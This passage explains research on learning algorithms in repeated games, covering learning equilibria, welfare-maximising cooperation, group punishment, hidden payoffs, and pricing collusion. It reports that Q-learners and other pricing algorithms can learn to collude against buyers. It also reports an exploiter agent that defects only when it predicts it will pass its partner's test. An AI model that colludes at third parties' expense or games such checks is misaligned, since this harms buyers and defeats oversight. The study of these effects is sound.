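But a partner can exploit this flexibility. A learner that accepts either standard ends up with equal payoffs if its partner accepts only equal payoffs. In the example, the first player then gets 2 instead of 3, which is still better than fighting. An owner who expects a flexible partner therefore has reason to deploy a stubborn learner.

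### Choosing an algorithm is also a game

Owners face the same temptation when choosing between S++ and Bully. In Chicken, two copies of S++ each earn 3 a round, Bully earns 4 against S++ while S++ earns 1, and two Bullies each earn 0. The owners' choice is therefore also a game of Chicken, with the same payoffs. Improving S++ wouldn't solve this, because the faster it learns its best reply to Bully, the more attractive Bully becomes.

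Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither designer can gain by switching to a different algorithm while the other designer's stays the same. This has to hold for every game in a given class, because the players don't know at first which game they are in. Two algorithms that converge to a Nash equilibrium when they play each other may still fail this condition, because a designer might gain by switching, for example from S++ to Bully.

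Brafman and Tennenholtz construct such an equilibrium for games in which each player sees both players' moves and payoffs:

1. The players try every pair of actions once, in a fixed order. This takes four rounds if each has two actions.
2. They calculate a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game and play it from then on. If there are several, a shared rule selects one.
3. If one player departs from this plan, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff, learning any payoffs it hasn't yet seen along the way.

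Each player soon averages close to its payoff in that Nash equilibrium, and a player who deviates very probably gains almost nothing. The number of rounds this takes grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required accuracy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the only single-round equilibrium is mutual defection, so the guaranteed payoff is only about 1 per round.

A second version aims for the highest total payoff and lets the players pay each other. In the uneven Bach or Stravinsky, they would always play B, and the first player would pay the second 1.5, leaving each with 2.5. This works only if players can transfer payoffs, as they can with money. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2012) also presents algorithms that remain in equilibrium if players temporarily fail to follow them.

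#### Agreeing on what to maximise

Brafman and Tennenholtz's first construction can sustain a poor outcome. *Towards cooperation in learning games*, by Clifton and Riché of the Center on Long-Term Risk, therefore concerns learning equilibria that also maximise a welfare function. Their method, learning tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise the welfare function and another to minimise the partner's payoff. It uses the first policy as long as the partner seems to be learning to maximise the same function, and otherwise punishes the partner with the second for one episode of 20 moves.

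Recognising defection is difficult because an honest partner also plays badly while it is still learning. The learner compares two explanations of the partner's recent moves, one in which the partner is learning to cooperate and sometimes explores at random, and one without that assumption. If the first fits clearly worse, the learner punishes the partner.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, pairs of these learners reached the cooperative payoffs. They also reached them when paired with an exploiter that had access to the test and behaved selfishly only when it predicted that it would pass. Clifton and Riché suggest that the exploiter eventually predicted punishment and so cooperated.

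An earlier draft, *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, proves a result for the case where each player can verify whether its partner is following the agreed algorithm. If the players can also learn the cooperative and punishing policies accurately enough, and some other conditions hold, their algorithms form a learning equilibrium and converge to an outcome that is at least locally optimal for the chosen welfare function. The proof doesn't cover players who have to infer their partner's algorithm from its moves alone.

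The owners still need to agree on a welfare function beforehand. If one learner maximises the total payoff and the other the Nash product, each can fail the other's test, although either would do well with a copy of itself. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the general danger that if each player picks the equilibrium it slightly prefers, the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

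According to Clifton and Riché, owners can agree on a welfare function even before they know which environment their learners will face. The owners may also need a tie-breaking rule, since outcomes can have the same total, as (3, 2) and (2, 3) do in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Clifton and Riché treat the choice of welfare function as an ethical judgement for the owners. But if owners can predict which function will favour them, their interests in that choice conflict, so the bargaining problem moves from the learners to their owners.

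### Groups

Punishment is less precise in a group. Suppose each of five players can pay 1 to give everyone, including itself, 0.5. If all pay, each ends up with 1.5. If one stops, it gets 2 and the others get 1. If the other four punish it by stopping too, everyone gets 0. If only one of them stops, the original defector loses 0.5, but so does each of the three players still paying. The punisher gains 0.5, so the others may mistake it for a second defector.

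If players see only the total contribution, they can't tell whom to punish. A penalty aimed at one player, such as the "zap" in CleanUp-lite, spares the others but requires knowing who was responsible. Learners trained only on their own payoffs didn't solve this problem in Leibo and colleagues' tests of Clean Up.

Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the folk theorem makes equilibria easier to compute in repeated games with two players, but that computing them is more complicated with three or more. They also describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so that third parties can punish it. In this model, a gradual change in conditions could suddenly shrink the largest group able to sustain cooperation from all the players to none.

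#### Companies and investors

Duque and colleagues (2026) tested Advantage Alignment with more players in a more complicated game, InvestESG. This is a simulated economy that by default has five companies and three investors and runs for 100 years. Each year, companies choose how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and investors choose which companies to fund. Heat, heavy rain and drought can destroy part of a company's capital. The risk rises over time, but it rises more slowly when the companies' total spending on mitigation has been higher. Each company pays the full cost of its own mitigation but shares the benefit with the others.

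With the original settings, Duque and colleagues found no clear social dilemma. Even investors that cared almost only about companies' environmental and social scores barely changed the outcome. In a simplified version, the researchers proved that a dilemma exists only when mitigation is effective enough to benefit the companies as a group but not enough to be profitable for a single company. They then raised mitigation's effectiveness in the full simulation and settled on 70 times the original value, where different incentives began to produce clearly different outcomes.

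The study compared Advantage Alignment with ordinary PPO learners, some of which received extra rewards for funding companies with high scores. Advantage Alignment ended with the most total wealth and spent the least on mitigation, yet it still lowered the final yearly chance of a damaging climate event to 48%, the lowest possible in the simulation. Companies shared the cost of mitigation and spent money when the risk was rising, and capital stayed more evenly distributed than with PPO.

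Duque and colleagues also trained PPO learners on the sum of everyone's rewards. This worked with up to two companies and two investors, but larger groups reached worse outcomes, while Advantage Alignment kept working with up to ten players in total. The researchers suspect that a learner has trouble telling how much its own action contributed to the summed reward.

It is less clear that Advantage Alignment solved a free-rider problem. In such a problem, we would expect selfish companies to spend too little on mitigation, but the PPO companies spent more than the Advantage Alignment companies. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to come from better timing and coordination.

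The Advantage Alignment companies shared one policy network, and so did the investors. The PPO learners had separate networks because they did worse when they shared one. The study doesn't show how a company using Advantage Alignment would fare among companies using other algorithms.

Duque and colleagues trace some of the cooperation to an estimation error. Early in training, a learner's estimate of its future payoff lags behind its improving play, so recent rounds tend to look better than expected. The Advantage Alignment formula then rewards moves that benefit the other players, whether or not those players have been helpful. At first, this is similar to adding their payoffs to the learner's own, but the effect fades as the estimates catch up.

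### Hidden and changing payoffs

In Crandall and colleagues' studies with people, both players knew all the payoffs. When a player can't see its partner's payoffs, the partner may gain by pretending to have different ones. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this with two games that the player can't tell apart.

| Actions | Payoffs in game 1 | Payoffs in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first action | 6, 0 | 6, 9 |
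| First player chooses the first, partner the second | 0, 100 | 0, 1 |
| First player chooses the second, partner the first | 5, −100 | 5, 11 |
| Both choose the second action | 1, 500 | 1, 10 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose the second action in game 1 and the first action in game 2. In game 2, the partner can behave as if the game were game 1. The first player can't tell the difference, so it also chooses the second action. The partner's payoff rises from 9 to 10, and the first player's falls from 6 to 1. Therefore, no pair of algorithms can guarantee both players their equilibrium payoffs in every such game while leaving neither with a reason to deviate.

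Payoffs that change between rounds create a similar problem. Suppose two players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but in one round out of ten each player faces a penalty of 10 for cooperating, which only that player can observe. If the two players' penalty rounds never coincide, both benefit from excusing each other's defections in those rounds. A player gains 12 by defecting in its own penalty round and loses 3 when its partner defects in the other, so each comes out 9 points ahead every ten rounds. But each can also claim a penalty that doesn't exist. A learner that punishes every defection loses this benefit, while one that accepts every excuse can be exploited. Limiting each player to one exception in ten rounds would help, but only if both know how often penalty rounds occur.

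Private observations of past play also cause trouble, because players who receive different signals don't share a common record of what happened. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that some equilibria then require each player to keep updating its beliefs about the other's beliefs, using the whole history. Learners that remember only a fixed number of rounds generally can't do this.

### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

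Cooperation between players can also harm people outside the game. Suppose two sellers each offer 3 or 4 units, production is free, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units. The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they pay.

| Units offered | Sellers' profits | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 18, 18 | 18 |
| 3 and 4 | 15, 20 | 24.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 16, 16 | 32 |

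For the sellers, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which offering 3 units counts as cooperating. Mutual cooperation raises their combined profit by 4 and reduces the buyers' gain by 14. Maximizing a welfare function that counts only the sellers would still lead to mutual cooperation.

Q-learners can arrive at such an arrangement without exchanging messages or being told to collude. If a seller has learned to offer 4 units after its rival does, the rival earns lower profits after its extra sale. With d = 0.9 and permanent punishment, offering 4 units is worth 20 + 0.9 × 160 = 164 to the rival, while continuing to offer 3 is worth 180. As its table entries move towards these values, the rival learns to keep the price high. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein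 in which Q-learners sustained high prices through rewards and punishments.

#### What the proofs cover

Bertrand and colleagues prove that two copies of a Q-learner can move from permanent defection to cooperation when they share one table, remember one round and start with optimistic entries. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 4, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. With a discount factor of d = 0.9, permanent mutual defection is worth 10. If the entry for cooperating after mutual defection starts somewhat above 10, the entry for defecting eventually falls below it, and both copies cooperate.

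At first the copies of the learner alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which makes defecting after mutual cooperation worth about 24.2. If their initial value for cooperating in that situation is between 24.2 and 40, they eventually prefer cooperating and do so in every round, having learned win-stay, lose-shift. A second theorem extends the result to copies that sometimes make random moves.

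This strategy is stable only if d exceeds the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. This ratio is 1/3 in the example. For the two sellers above it would be 1, so the proof doesn't apply to them, although trigger strategies could still keep their prices high. A larger limitation is that both copies learn together using the same table, whereas competing companies would normally train their algorithms separately.

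Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' convergence theorem covers separate Q-learners. Applied to pricing, it means that sellers who start close enough to a high-price equilibrium will probably stay there, provided they see each other's moves and learn in small enough steps. But competitive pricing can also be an equilibrium where sellers stay, so the researchers' claim that collusion is an inherent feature of this kind of learning goes further than their theorem.

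In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) use a different algorithm to study which equilibrium learners reach. Each company holds a belief about its rivals' strategies, plays roughly the best reply, and replaces the belief if observations contradict it. It also occasionally replaces a belief that observations have not contradicted, more often when it expects low profits. An arrangement that leaves one company badly off therefore breaks down more easily than one that satisfies everyone, much as with the S-algorithm.

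Wang and Wu prove that as random exploration and testing errors become rare, the companies spend almost all their time near equilibria that maximise the lowest profit. In a market where companies choose quantities, every such outcome is collusive if the companies are patient, remember enough and observe the market accurately, and the designer chooses suitable settings. Identical companies can come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. A longer memory never lowers the minimum profit at these equilibria, measured by the companies' own beliefs. This result requires every company to use this type of algorithm, but it doesn't require a favourable starting point.

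#### Whether real markets work this way

Other algorithms can learn to compete. A mean-based algorithm rarely chooses actions whose average past payoff is clearly below that of another action, and it doesn't use the history to punish a rival's last move. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) gives a convergence guarantee for such algorithms. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) cites a similar contrast in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Q-learning can go through collusive phases in these auctions, while mean-based algorithms converge to the Nash equilibrium. Whether pricing software colludes may therefore depend on which algorithms companies use.

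Researchers also disagree about how much time and what conditions learning requires. The Q-learners in Kasberger and colleagues' experiments trained for at least 100 million rounds, and they cooperated much less when their partners kept changing. Sellers in a real market may face new competitors and changing demand long before such learners settle on a strategy.

The evidence from real markets is more worrying. Bertrand and colleagues report that by 2015 a third of Amazon's largest third-party sellers used automated pricing. They also describe a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing tools spread after 2017. Adopting the tools raised profit margins only when several competitors used them. We would expect this pattern from collusion, but we can't tell from higher margins alone whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

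Bertrand and colleagues hope that studying how algorithms learn to collude will help regulators write better rules. The results suggest some possible rules, such as limiting how much pricing software can remember about competitors or requiring algorithms that don't retaliate. Sellers have little reason to adopt these limits voluntarily, because they earn more when prices stay high.
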